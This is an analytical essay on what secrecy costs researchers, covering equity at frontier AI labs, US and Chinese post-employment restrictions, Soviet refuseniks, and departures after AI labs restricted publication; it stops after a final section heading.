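In *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), the economist Daniel Gross studied how secrecy orders affected companies with inventions. During the Second World War, the US patent office issued secrecy orders on about 11,000 patent applications, most heavily in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. It lifted nearly all of them when the war ended, which made it possible to follow what happened to the companies and their inventions afterward.

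Gross found that companies whose patent applications had been put under secrecy orders moved their patenting away from the affected kinds of technology, and that the shift lasted until at least 1960, some fifteen years after the government lifted the orders. Secrecy also made the inventions harder to turn into products and led other inventors to build on them less. The orders did appear to keep sensitive technology out of public view, as intended.

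These wartime orders lasted only a few years, and the companies could profit from their patents afterward. If such short orders still had effects in 1960, an order that the government renews for decades is likely to damage an invention's commercial value more. However, Gross studied companies, so the figures do not show what individual inventors lost. Most industrial scientists sign over their patents to their employer when they join, so they lose little directly from a secrecy order. The people who lose the most are independent inventors, founders whose company depends on one patent, and anyone who had hoped to start a business with their invention.

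### What frontier AI researchers own

AI researchers usually own a stake in their work through equity, meaning shares or share options in their employer. A share option gives an employee the right to buy a share later at a price fixed in advance. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give an employee a share once they have worked for long enough, a condition known as vesting. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that most stock units at Anthropic vest over four years.

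Anthropic began selling shares to the public on 19 November 2026 at $83 each. Its filings give the best recent figures on what staff at a frontier AI lab own. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026), options and stock units covered about 2.8 billion shares, worth $232.5 billion at the offer price. Dividing this by about 5,300 employees gives nearly $44 million each. Employees must pay an average of $2.91 a share to exercise their options, which reduces the total by only about $5 billion. Some former employees also hold options, so the average for current staff is lower.

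The $44 million figure is not a reliable guide to what a typical employee has, because the filing does not show how the shares are divided, and early employees got far more shares at far lower prices. Reuters' *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* reports that options granted through 2023 and still outstanding at the end of that year let staff buy shares for an average of 52 cents. Ten thousand of those options would have been worth about $825,000 at the offer price.

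Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimated that about 5,100 Anthropic employees, or 96 percent, held equity worth more than $1 million, and that about 2,800 held more than $10 million, as Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* reports. If so, the median employee had a little over $10 million, about a quarter of the average of over $40 million given in Fore (2026), *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth*. Hill estimated that nearly 600 people held more than $100 million, while Fore reported that at least 400 early hires did. The research firm Sacra counted only vested equity, and estimated that about 2,800 current and former employees had at least $1 million of it. Reuters could not verify either firm's estimates.

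Founders own much more. Each of Anthropic's seven founders has between 230 and 240 million shares, worth $19 billion to $20 billion at the offer price, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* (2026). They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would leave each with nearly $4 billion.

The filings also allow a rough estimate of how much of ordinary pay comes as equity. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic recorded $2.2 billion of stock-based pay as an expense in the first half of 2026, compared with $286 million in the first half of 2025. For 5,300 people, the 2026 figure is equivalent to about $830,000 each per year. If average cash pay were $400,000, equity would make up about two-thirds of the total. The true share was probably higher, because the figure leaves out restricted stock units, which the company did not have to count as an expense until the listing went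 ahead. The average also hides large differences, though equity matters even in junior jobs. A 2024 Anthropic advertisement for an administrative post, found by Reuters, offered a salary of $140,000 to $190,000 and described equity as "a major component of the total compensation".

Competition for well-known researchers has pushed pay much higher. A March 2026 Wall Street Journal article, republished by Mint, reports that some had received offers worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and that OpenAI had stopped making new employees wait before their stock began to vest. Researchers do not always take the larger offer. Anthropic refused to match Meta's offers in 2025 and, according to its chief executive, lost only two people to Meta.

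The usual extra pay that compensates for classified work is small compared with equity at a frontier AI lab. The average worker with an intelligence agency clearance would need about 65 years to earn $10 million, or 55 with an 18 percent raise. A government would find it hard to match that equity through salaries, even if it paid several times its normal rates.

However, researchers who leave for secret work normally keep their vested shares and lose only the unvested ones, along with any future grants. On 30 September, Anthropic's option holders had paper gains of $119 billion, of which $73 billion had vested and $46 billion had not, according to Reuters. Restricted stock units were worth another $85 billion at the offer price, and most of them had not vested either. The unvested equity therefore came to more than $100 billion, an average of about $20 million per employee, though most people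 had less.

New recruits stand to lose less from a move, and their loss is less certain. Someone who joined in 2021 could buy shares for under a dollar. Someone who joins in December 2026 receives shares that investors already value highly, and their price may rise or fall. The Anthropic figures also describe one of the most successful start-ups in history, while many others fail and leave their employees with worthless options. A fair comparison for someone now choosing between a frontier AI lab and a secret laboratory would use the expected value of new grants, not the gains of people who joined five years earlier.

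The listing has changed the financial cost of leaving. Before it, employees could usually sell their shares only when the company arranged a sale. Reuters reports that staff other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day of trading, and can sell up to another 35 percent after the company publishes its results for 2026. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, 17 percent above the offer price. The lower pay of classified work may now matter less to employees who have already sold enough, since someone with $10 million in vested shares can live comfortably on a government salary. More recent hires have yet to earn most of their equity, so for several years they would lose the most by leaving.

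## Limits on travel, emigration and later jobs

Scientists still face restrictions after they leave classified work. American rules mostly limit what they may write. China also restricts which jobs they may take and when they may go abroad. The Soviet Union stopped some scientists from emigrating for more than a decade.

### Prepublication review in the United States

In the 1950s, the CIA began requiring a small number of officials to submit their later writings for approval, a lifelong duty called prepublication review. The requirement now covers the intelligence agencies and parts of the departments of State, Justice, Defense and Homeland Security, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Prepublication review can't improve while overclassification surges*.

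The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, set common rules for these checks in July 2024. The rules, attached to ODNI's *Clarification of Requirement Included in Intelligence Community Directive 711*, apply to anyone who got access to classified intelligence through one of the agencies, including contractors and congressional staff. They must submit any private writing that a well-informed insider might reasonably think contains or derives from classified intelligence. The examples include scholarly papers, résumés, book reviews, social media posts and fiction.

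Authors need approval before they show a draft to a co-author, an editor or a peer reviewer who lacks permission to see such intelligence. A former NSA mathematician who wants to write a paper with a university colleague may therefore need approval before the colleague can read the first draft. The review works as follows:

1. The author sends the draft to the agency where he or she last worked.
2. If the draft touches on other agencies' secrets, the first agency should pass it to them within 10 business days, and they should reply within 15.
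3. The first agency should send the author a single answer within 30 business days, or 90 days for a book. It must mark which passages the author may publish, must change or must leave out.
4. If the agency refuses, the author has 60 business days to appeal, and a different official should decide within another 30.

If the agencies meet every target, a paper refused at first and then allowed on appeal takes about three months to clear, plus the time the author needs to prepare the appeal. A rival could easily publish first in that time, and in the races that Hill and Stein studied, papers that came second received about a fifth fewer citations.

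The agencies do not have to meet the targets. Just Security's *The New Intelligence Community Directive on Prepublication Review*, written by critics of the system who welcomed many of the 2024 changes, notes that an agency that misses them only has to update the author every four weeks until the review ends. Before the new rules, reviewing a book could take years, even at agencies whose policies aimed for 30 days. Some authors gave up, and others published without seeking approval.

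Reviewers have also objected to passages for reasons other than secrecy, such as embarrassment to officials. When John Bolton, President Trump's former national security adviser, submitted his memoir, a career official spent hundreds of hours reviewing it and concluded that it no longer contained classified information. White House officials told her not to issue a final decision, and a political appointee with no experience of such reviews began another review. A paper on number theory is unlikely to attract such interference, but its author is no better protected against ordinary delay.

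The 2024 rules are narrower than many of the policies they replaced. ODNI's own staff, for example, previously had to submit anything they wanted to publish that discussed national security. ODNI later explained in a memorandum that authors can skip the review if they have a factual basis for thinking an informed insider would not consider the material classified. A codebreaker who takes up marine biology should therefore have little to submit. Most scientists who leave secret work stay closer to their old field, where it is harder to be sure that material would not be considered classified.

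Approval protects authors from punishment by the intelligence agencies, but it does not rule out prosecution. Scientists who never had access to compartments may have to submit less of their writing for review. According to Just Security, one of the two main nondisclosure forms, used for ordinary classified information, requires people to check with an official only if they are unsure whether something is secret. The other, used for compartments, requires them to submit any writing that describes the secret work or that they have reason to believe derives from it.

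American courts have upheld the system. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. He had to hand over his earnings from the book, although the government did not claim in court that it contained classified information. Five former government employees later challenged the rules as a violation of free speech. A trial court dismissed their case in April 2020, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, which campaigns for changes to the system. The Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), finding the rules "reasonable" and clear enough for authors to follow. The five petitioned the Supreme Court that November, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Edgar v. Haines (formerly Edgar v. Ratcliffe)*. The Court declined to hear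 the case.

A Just Security article reports that many people, including one of its authors, have turned down national security posts because of the lifelong duty. It gives no numbers, and people who write about policy for a living probably mind the duty more than the average physicist does.

### American rules on travel and foreign employers

Since 2017, people with American security clearances have had to report private trips abroad in advance and usually wait for approval. This makes it harder to accept a late invitation to a foreign conference. The reporting requirement normally ends when the person no longer has access to secrets. Former staff can then travel or emigrate like anyone else, although they must still keep the secrets.

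Some former intelligence staff may not work for foreign governments for at least 30 months after leaving certain posts. Directive 712 in ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* covers the rules on such jobs. This could rule out a well-paid job at a foreign state laboratory for a scientist, who could still work at most universities and private companies.

### China's waiting period

China limits later jobs and travel much more directly. Its State Secrets Law, revised in February 2024, divides people in secret posts into core, important and ordinary staff. All of them need approval before going abroad, and officials must refuse if they think the trip would endanger national security (Xinhua, *中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法*, 2024).

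In China, people who leave a secret post enter a waiting period. Under the State Council's *中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法实施条例* (2024), the regulations that implement the Law on Guarding State Secrets, the employer collects their documents and devices, cancels their access to secret computer systems and sets the length of the wait. Until it ends, they may not take jobs or go abroad in breach of the rules. Afterward, they must still protect what they know. NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024) shows that the 2010 version of the law limited jobs during the wait but did not mention leaving the country.

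Xie's (2021) law-journal article *涉密型雇员流动的法律规制* reports that limits on where employees who hold secrets can work next usually last two to three years for core staff, one to two years for important staff and six months for ordinary staff.

During the waiting period, Chinese law forbids only jobs and trips that break the rules, so someone could presumably take an unrelated job. According to Radio Free Asia (2024), however, state television reported that people may not work or leave the country at all.

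It is often unclear which jobs break the rules. Xie argues that this leaves too much to the employer, who decides how to classify each person, how long they must wait within the permitted range and, in practice, which companies they can't join. Employers also have a commercial reason to keep staff away from competitors, and Xie thinks they tend to choose long waits and forbid many employers.

A rocket researcher named Zhang became the best-known example in 2018. He left a state institute in Xi'an for a private company that reportedly raised his pay from 120,000 yuan a year to about a million. The institute said he was an important holder of secrets with a two-year waiting period and had left without permission. It asked arbitrators to order him to return for that period. A writer asked online why someone whose departure could supposedly affect China's moon landing had been stuck near the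 bottom of a state institute. Xie thinks the institute misunderstood the law, which does not require people to spend the waiting period with their old employer. Two years there at his old salary would have cost Zhang about 1.76 million yuan in lost pay.

Chinese companies that use contracts to keep former staff from joining rivals normally have to compensate them. If the contract sets no amount, courts can award 30 percent of the employee's average monthly pay. When Xie was writing, people serving a waiting period for state secrets had no right to compensation. The 2024 law provides for benefits or compensation for people whose rights secrecy has limited, but it sets no amount. Under the 30 percent rule, Zhang would have received only 36,000 yuan a year, about 4 percent of the raise he would have lost.

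In Taiwan, former defense staff who handled state secrets need permission to go abroad during their first three years after leaving the job, under the Ministry of National Defense's *國防部所屬經核定涉及國家機密退離職人員申請出境作業規定* (2023). The ministry's offices can extend this period once, normally by up to three more years. Separate rules cover trips to mainland China.

### Soviet scientists who could not leave

The Soviet Union had no published limit on how long officials could refuse someone an exit visa because of past access to secrets. People denied exit visas became known as refuseniks.

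Victor Brailovsky, a specialist in cybernetics, and his wife Irma, a computer scientist, applied to leave the Soviet Union in 1972. Four years later officials gave Victor permission to go to Israel but refused Irma. Carr reports in *Soviets Urged to Shorten Life of State Secrets* that they said she had been able "to listen and hear something secret" at work. Officials did not need to show that Irma knew any particular secret, and their refusal kept Victor in the country too. The couple reached Israel in 1987.

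Shortly after the Brailovskys left, 70 scientists from 12 countries asked the Soviet government to tell people about any such limits before they began secret work, and to delay emigration for no more than a year after their last access. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported the appeal and said that about 239 Jewish scientists had waited years for exit visas. More than 100 refuseniks met in Moscow that month to discuss the problem, and many said they had never had access to classified material.

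Soviet authorities barred scientists from leaving because they knew secrets, or supposedly knew them. They also punished scientists for asking to leave. According to Chemistry World (1987), an institute might dismiss applicants on the day they applied. Applicants could lose access to laboratories and libraries, the right to publish and even their doctorates, and their colleagues might be forbidden to quote them. Many then had to take jobs such as janitor or lift operator, because the authorities could prosecute people without work for "parasitism".

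Secrecy alone cannot explain why Soviet scientists lost their jobs after applying to emigrate. Applicants who knew nothing secret could lose their laboratories, while scientists who knew a great deal could keep theirs if they never applied to leave. Scientists who protested about political trials were treated similarly. Brown (1979) notes in *Soviet Dissident Scientists, 1966-78*, a US Army study that collected more than 550 names, that such scientists often lost their clearances, their jobs and their access to laboratories. The authorities seem to have punished both groups for disloyalty. Stories of physicists sweeping floors therefore greatly overstate the damage that secret work by itself did to Soviet careers.

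Refusals continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. In February 1994 the head of Russia's visa office said that secrecy was still keeping about 6,000 people from going abroad (Altshuler, 1996, *Human Rights and State Secrecy*). Only 180 of them had reapplied to emigrate, and the rest wanted to make temporary trips. The figure covers everyone with past access to secrets, so the number of scientists among them is unknown.

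Russia set up an appeals commission in 1993, and Altshuler, who campaigned for the refuseniks, reports that it overturned about 90 percent of refusals. This suggests many of the secrets were no longer worth protecting. But few refuseniks had the energy to appeal, and the government wanted to reassure Western critics, so the commission may not have seen typical cases. A 1996 law limited the restriction to five years after a person's last access to secrets and let officials ask the commission to add another five.

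| Rule | What it limits | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| American nondisclosure and prepublication review | Speech and writing | For life |
| American travel reporting | Private trips abroad | While the person has access to secrets |
| Chinese waiting period | New jobs and trips abroad | Six months to three years |
| Taiwanese exit control | Trips abroad | Three years, normally up to six with an extension |
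| Russian law of 1996 | Trips abroad and emigration | Five years, or up to ten |
| Soviet practice | Emigration | No published limit |

The length of a restriction is a poor guide to how much it hurts a career. A lifelong duty to submit drafts for review may delay each of an American scientist's papers by six weeks, while a two-year ban on working for a competitor can make a Chinese engineer lose a job offer that won't come again.

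### Travel limits on Chinese AI researchers

China has begun to limit travel by people who work for private AI companies and may never have held a secret post. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, but had not banned them from going.

Bloomberg reported a stricter policy in May 2026. Its article, which The Straits Times published as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, cites unnamed people who said that some founders, researchers and executives at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need approval before any trip abroad. Officials were choosing people for their importance to the country as well as for their rank or employer. Alibaba, DeepSeek and the industry ministry did not respond to questions, and it was unclear how many people the policy affected.

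In September, Bloomberg's sources said that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that two of the sources said officials had already notified several people. Both stories come from Bloomberg and rely on anonymous sources, so the second only weakly confirms the first. But they fit China's longstanding practice of restricting travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state firms.

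The Chinese government has openly adopted a related measure. Rules that took effect on 15 September 2026 allow officials to stop anyone they judge a danger to China's "industrial or technological security" from leaving the country (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). They also cover people who break technology export rules (Pandey, *China Tightens Travel Rules, Imposes Exit Bans Over National & Tech Security Concerns*, 2026). These powers allow bans on particular people, so they do not confirm that ordinary AI researchers need permission for every trip.

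At least one travel ban came before the new rules. The *Financial Times* reported that Chinese officials had barred two co-founders of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, from leaving China while they investigated its sale to Meta. The Chinese government later ordered Meta to undo the $2 billion deal.

The Straits Times suggests that such limits could push ambitious engineers to go abroad earlier in their careers, before officials take an interest in them. Nobody has yet measured whether this is happening. If the reports are right, leading Chinese AI researchers already face one of the restrictions of secret work without having agreed to it, so they would lose less by joining a classified project.

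### Returning to open research

American rules may require a scientist returning to a university or an ordinary company to have their résumé reviewed. A scientist who wants to describe secret work in any detail may have to wait up to six weeks, or longer if the agency is late, and many vacancies close sooner. The safest course is to get a short description approved before leaving and reuse it for every application.

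Applicants for university research jobs have to describe their research plans and give a talk about their past work. A former weapons physicist can discuss only open work, which may be a doctoral thesis from ten years earlier. The hiring committee may believe the secret work was excellent and still be unable to count it. Under Stanford's policy on openness in research, the university should not consider scholarly work in hiring and promotion unless the whole faculty board that reviews those decisions can examine it.

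Many American universities refuse to do classified research on campus, so professors there cannot continue secret projects in their university laboratories. A junior professor who spends two of the roughly six years before a tenure decision on classified consulting has only about four left to produce work that counts toward tenure. Some universities run separate sites for classified research, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Scientists can move to these sites more easily, but usually into staff jobs without tenure.

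Chinese universities are more willing to accept secret work, even from students. The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences' *中国科学院大学涉密研究生与涉密学位论文管理实施细则* allows classified theses, although theses should normally be public. The supervisor must already hold a secret post and should divide up the project so that the student learns as few secrets as possible. These students start their careers without a thesis that outside employers can read.

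Scientists who leave classified work may also find it hard to use what they know. China's State Council forbids them to use state secrets to serve another organization or make a profit. A chemist might have learned in a secret laboratory that one way of making an alloy always fails. She will probably avoid that method in her next job, and nobody could stop her, but telling her colleagues why would reveal a secret, so she may have to let them waste months trying it.

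Some skills learned in classified work are useful to almost no other employers. Suppose an experienced warhead designer is worth $250,000 a year to a weapons laboratory but $150,000 to any other employer, who would use only the designer's general physics. The laboratory can keep the designer by paying a little over $150,000 a year. Blank years in a scientist's record lead employers to underestimate the scientist, but this problem would remain even if other employers knew exactly how good the designer was, because they would have no use for most of the skill.

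### Where former insiders can go

Classified work makes some jobs easier to get, because defense contractors and government agencies compete for people who already hold a clearance. A physicist at Los Alamos may be able to choose among weapons laboratories, intelligence agencies and private contractors, some of which would not have considered the same physicist straight from a university.

The additional jobs open to scientists with a clearance are mostly in one country, because a clearance from one government is rarely of much use with another. In the United States, an employer can usually reinstate a clearance if the person left cleared work less than about two years ago, but after that the person may need a new investigation. A scientist who returns to cleared work after five years at a university may therefore have to wait for clearance again.

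There are few figures on how many scientists leave secret work. The *Washington Post* reported in January 2018 that the NSA was losing about 6 percent of its science, technology and mathematics staff a year, and 8 or 9 percent of its hackers, many of them to better-paid private jobs. About a quarter of all American employees quit their jobs each year at that time, though that figure includes restaurant and shop workers, who change jobs often. The NSA's low rate could mean that its scientists liked the work, wanted to keep their government pensions or had trouble finding other work. The higher rate among hackers suggests that people leave more readily when private companies can use their skills.

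Chinese court records offer a cruder measure. Xie searched for judgments that mentioned both trade secrets and an employee's departure, and found 25 from 2010 and 2,518 from 2019. Part of the rise may come from courts putting more judgments online. The count shows that disputes over departing staff became common, but not how many scientists left classified work, because it covers companies' secrets rather than the state's.

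Some scientists leave classified work for very different fields. Nick Patterson spent about 20 years as a cryptographer for the British and then the American government. He later joined the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies, then took up genetics at the Broad Institute in Massachusetts, a research center where he could publish. Methods for finding patterns in coded messages also help with share prices and DNA, so he could show new employers his skills without disclosing his classified work.

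The founder of that hedge fund, James Simons, had also been a codebreaker. In the 1960s he worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a private organization that did secret work for the NSA and let its mathematicians spend about half their time on their own research. Simons used that time to write mathematics papers. The institute fired him in 1968 after he publicly opposed the Vietnam War, and Stony Brook University hired him to run its mathematics department.

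Patterson and Simons are famous because they did so well, and both were mathematicians with skills that outsiders wanted. Simons could also show Stony Brook published work, because his employer had let him spend half his week on his own research. Someone who had spent the same four years entirely on secret codes would have had no papers from that time.

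## What happened when AI labs restricted publication

AI companies provide a partial test of whether researchers leave when they cannot publish. Several have tightened or relaxed their publication rules in the past ten years, and AI researchers change jobs often, so a strong effect should show up quickly. The test is only partial because corporate secrecy is milder than classification, and staff can usually still publish something. A few researchers have said they left because of the restrictions. But in the best-documented case, Google DeepMind, most researchers who left recently joined labs that also keep their main methods secret.

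### Apple lets its researchers publish

Until late 2016, Apple did not allow its AI researchers to publish. 9to5Mac's *Apple’s artificial intelligence work is being hurt by its extreme secrecy* (2015) summarizes a Bloomberg article in which Richard Zemel, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, called the company "off the scale in terms of secrecy." According to AppleInsider's *Apple's secrecy hampering AI development, report says*, Apple told its AI staff to lock their offices when they left and did not tell them about similar teams. The secrecy was reportedly deterring recruits who worried about losing touch with other scientists, although Apple was hiring dozens of people at the time.

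Apple's ban on publishing AI research had hurt its hiring, Fortune (2016) reported. In November 2016 Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, said that Apple's secrecy could stop it from hiring the best people, and that Facebook attracted them by letting them publish, according to Business Insider. The next month Ruslan Salakhutdinov, a professor whom Apple had hired in October to direct its AI research, gave a talk at a major conference in Barcelona with a slide that read "Can we publish? Yes", as domain-b's *Apple to start publishing its AI research* (2016) reports. He aimed to attract and keep talented staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research* (2016). Apple's first AI paper came out within weeks.

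Apple changed less than its announcement suggested. A year later, BuzzFeed News could find only four Apple papers on the main public site for AI preprints, whereas Facebook had posted 125 there in 2016 alone. Apple had started a blog about its research, but the posts named teams instead of individual researchers. Yuhuai Wu, a student whom Apple had tried to recruit, said his biggest concern was whether he would still be visible to other researchers if he worked there. Another researcher said Apple had refused to tell a friend of his, even vaguely, what job it wanted the friend to do.

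These are opinions, many of them from academics and competitors. Nobody seems to have counted the people who turned Apple down, or checked whether more people accepted its offers after 2016. Apple changed its policy partly to help recruitment, which shows that its managers thought the ban made hiring harder.

There is better evidence that companies in general publish in order to recruit. Ahmed's *Scientists and Firm-level Appropriation Strategy in Artificial Intelligence Research* used data on 200 million job advertisements and 1.1 million publications from the American AI industry, and found that companies that recruited harder published more AI papers, mostly in the fields where they were hiring. Companies with more vacancies might publish more simply because they do more research, so Ahmed compared companies whose business was more or less exposed to AI. That exposure affected how many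 AI specialists they needed but should not have affected their publishing directly.

Ahmed also found that these companies chose to publish papers with less commercial value. They seem to give scientists enough freedom to publish to make the job attractive, while keeping the most profitable findings secret. A researcher whose best work is also the most valuable to the company may therefore benefit little from a seemingly generous publication policy.

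It happened again at Apple in 2025. The Information's *Why Apple Is Losing Ground in the AI Talent War* reports that the team building Apple's AI models wanted to release several of them publicly. Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, refused, saying he worried people would think Apple had made too many compromises to run the models on iPhones. The team's leader, Ruoming Pang, left for Meta in July (Gurman, 2025, *Apple loses its top AI models executive to Meta’s hiring spree*).

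KrASIA's *Trapped by silence* attributes Pang's departure to secrecy and says Apple rejected a last appeal to publish the team's results. But it dates this appeal to 12 July, five days after Gurman reported that Pang was leaving, so the rejection cannot explain his decision. Earlier rejections and Meta's offer, reportedly worth $200 million, may have contributed.

### DeepMind tightens its rules

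Google DeepMind made its name with published science, including AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had made publishing harder. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the newspaper had spoken to seven current and former scientists, who described stricter vetting and more paperwork. Some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI had to wait six months before publication.

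Managers also blocked some papers altogether, including comparisons that made Google's Gemini models look bad, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. One former researcher told the *Financial Times* that being unable to publish was a "career killer". ITdaily reports that some people left directly because of the rules.

DeepMind replied that it had changed its policy but still shared a great deal of research. It pointed to the hundreds of papers it was still publishing, according to ZDNet Korea (2025), although insiders said papers on generative AI had become almost impossible to publish. Both claims could be true, since DeepMind also works on biology, mathematics and robotics. The company explained holding back a paper on security flaws in a rival's system by saying that it warns the other company first and gives it time to act before publishing.

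How much a six-month wait matters depends on the researcher. In a fast-moving field, another group can easily publish the same idea first. In the races that Hill and Stein studied, being beaten to publication did real but not career-ending harm. The "career killer" remark is more accurate for someone who joined DeepMind straight from a doctorate and whose managers never release their work on Gemini.

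### What the departure figures show

In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, Nolan (August 2026) published figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks where scientists and engineers work. Zeki followed 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, excluding managers, executives, interns and nontechnical staff. Zeki used only public information, so it may have missed some people.

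In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 of these specialists for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it was hiring about two. Its share of such hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers suggested the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to people who care about research.

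The timing gives only weak support for that idea. DeepMind merged with Google Brain, Google's other main AI group, in 2023 and began to concentrate on products, so the rules came during a much larger change. On 3 June 2025, two months after the *Financial Times* article, Fortune (2025) reported an estimate by SignalFire, a venture capital firm, that almost 11 engineers moved from DeepMind to Anthropic for every one who moved the other way. Many of those moves must have happened before the rules became public in April, though DeepMind may have tightened its rules gradually before then.

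Some DeepMind employment contracts forbid staff to join a competitor for up to a year after leaving, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). This makes departures harder to date, since a researcher who resigned in protest in April 2025 might not have appeared at another lab until April 2026.

If the publication rules were driving people out, specialists in generative AI should have left in the largest numbers, because the rules restricted them most. Zeki found that experts in language models and systems that combine text with images or sound made up 19.2 percent of the people who left in the previous year, but 15.6 percent of those who joined. If DeepMind hired two people for every one who left, this was not the net loss that Nolan's article describes, because for every 100 leavers the lab lost about 19 of these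 experts and gained about 31. Their share of the staff may have fallen while their number rose. Rivals were also competing hardest for these experts, so their higher share among leavers would be unsurprising even if DeepMind had published everything.

### Other reasons for leaving DeepMind

Three current and two former employees told Nolan that staff left for large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, or for shares in OpenAI and Anthropic that might rise sharply in value after the companies' stock-market listings. They also cited frustration with Google's position in the AI race and falling morale. Google's models were not competitive with the best American ones that summer, according to Fortune (2026).

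A former engineer also complained that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and then had to build products for Google. This complaint overlaps with the one about publishing, since a company that wants to sell a model has more reason to keep its methods secret. But a scientist who minds being told what to work on would still be unhappy if DeepMind lifted every restriction on papers.

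The AlphaFold researchers had published their work, and John Jumper, who led it, had shared a Nobel Prize with DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis. DeepMind then moved most of the team to other projects, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*. Jumper joined an internal team trying to improve Google's coding models, and in June 2026 he announced that he was leaving for Anthropic. Two AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, followed him. They probably didn't leave in order to write papers, since they could hardly expect to publish more about AI models at Anthropic.

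It is unclear how many of the AlphaFold team have left. Zeki counted 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 named authors as having left, while the *Financial Times* reported that nearly a quarter of the original papers' full-time DeepMind authors had. Zeki and the *Financial Times* used different lists, and may have treated people who moved to Isomorphic Labs, a sister company, differently.

People may also be reluctant to give their real reasons for leaving. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, some British contracts at DeepMind barred staff from ever criticizing Google, a clause that drew attention in October 2026 after researchers resigned over military work. Google then told staff that it would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Until then, someone who had left over the publication rules had some reason to say they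 left because of pay.

### Departures from OpenAI and Meta

According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), OpenAI promised at its founding in 2015 to encourage its researchers to publish their code and to share any patents with the world. Miles Brundage joined about three years later and eventually advised its executives on preparing for AI that rivals human ability. He resigned in October 2024 and publicly explained why.

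Brundage wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that it was hard for him to publish on every topic he cared about. He thought it reasonable for companies to have some limits and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's own, but the constraints had "become too much" for him. He also left because he wanted to be less biased and felt he had done much of what he set out to do, and he found it hard to say which reason mattered most. Business Insider reported that OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment on his departure.

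Brundage planned to start or join a nonprofit, where he would be free to publish, so his case is clearer than most of those at DeepMind. But permission to publish at OpenAI would not have solved his whole problem, because readers would still have suspected him of favoring his employer.

The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025 after growing frustrated with limits on what his team could publish. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), drawing on an article in *WIRED*, reports that his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other member of the team left around the same time. Anonymous insiders said OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing findings on the harm AI might do, such as job losses.

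OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, and that the team's analysis was rigorous. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that he did not want OpenAI to avoid hard subjects. He argued that because the company puts AI into the world, it has to take responsibility for the results. Managers who feel responsible for the effects of a finding may also want a say in how researchers present it, so Kwon's position is compatible with the kind of intervention Cunningham complained about.

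Both men worked on policy and economics and were not trying to publish instructions for building a model, so the company was probably worried about embarrassment or political trouble. In a similar, earlier dispute in 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive, criticized Helen Toner, then an OpenAI board member, for co-writing a paper on AI safety that implicitly criticized the company, according to Fortune (2024). Classification rules are supposed to protect only information whose release could harm national security, so officials should not stop an economist from publishing an unwelcome forecast. But they sometimes object for other reasons, as John Bolton found with his memoir.

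Meta's research group FAIR had long done its research openly. In autumn 2025 the company added another review that FAIR researchers had to pass before publishing, according to The Information's *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir in Its AI Group*. Yann LeCun, who had cofounded the group and used its openness to recruit, told colleagues that perhaps he should resign as its chief scientist. Meta denied that it had prevented anyone from publishing, according to heise online's *FAIR*.

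LeCun told Meta's staff in November that he would leave at the end of the year to start a company, according to Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025). The new company, AMI Labs, publishes research and presents itself as an alternative to the closed labs, according to Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We’re Building AI All Wrong*. He may have left partly in order to publish, but The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* describes other grievances. Meta had made someone else chief scientist of its new superintelligence group, which reportedly contributed to his thoughts of leaving, and he rejected the company's approach to AI.

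### Most leavers joined other secretive labs

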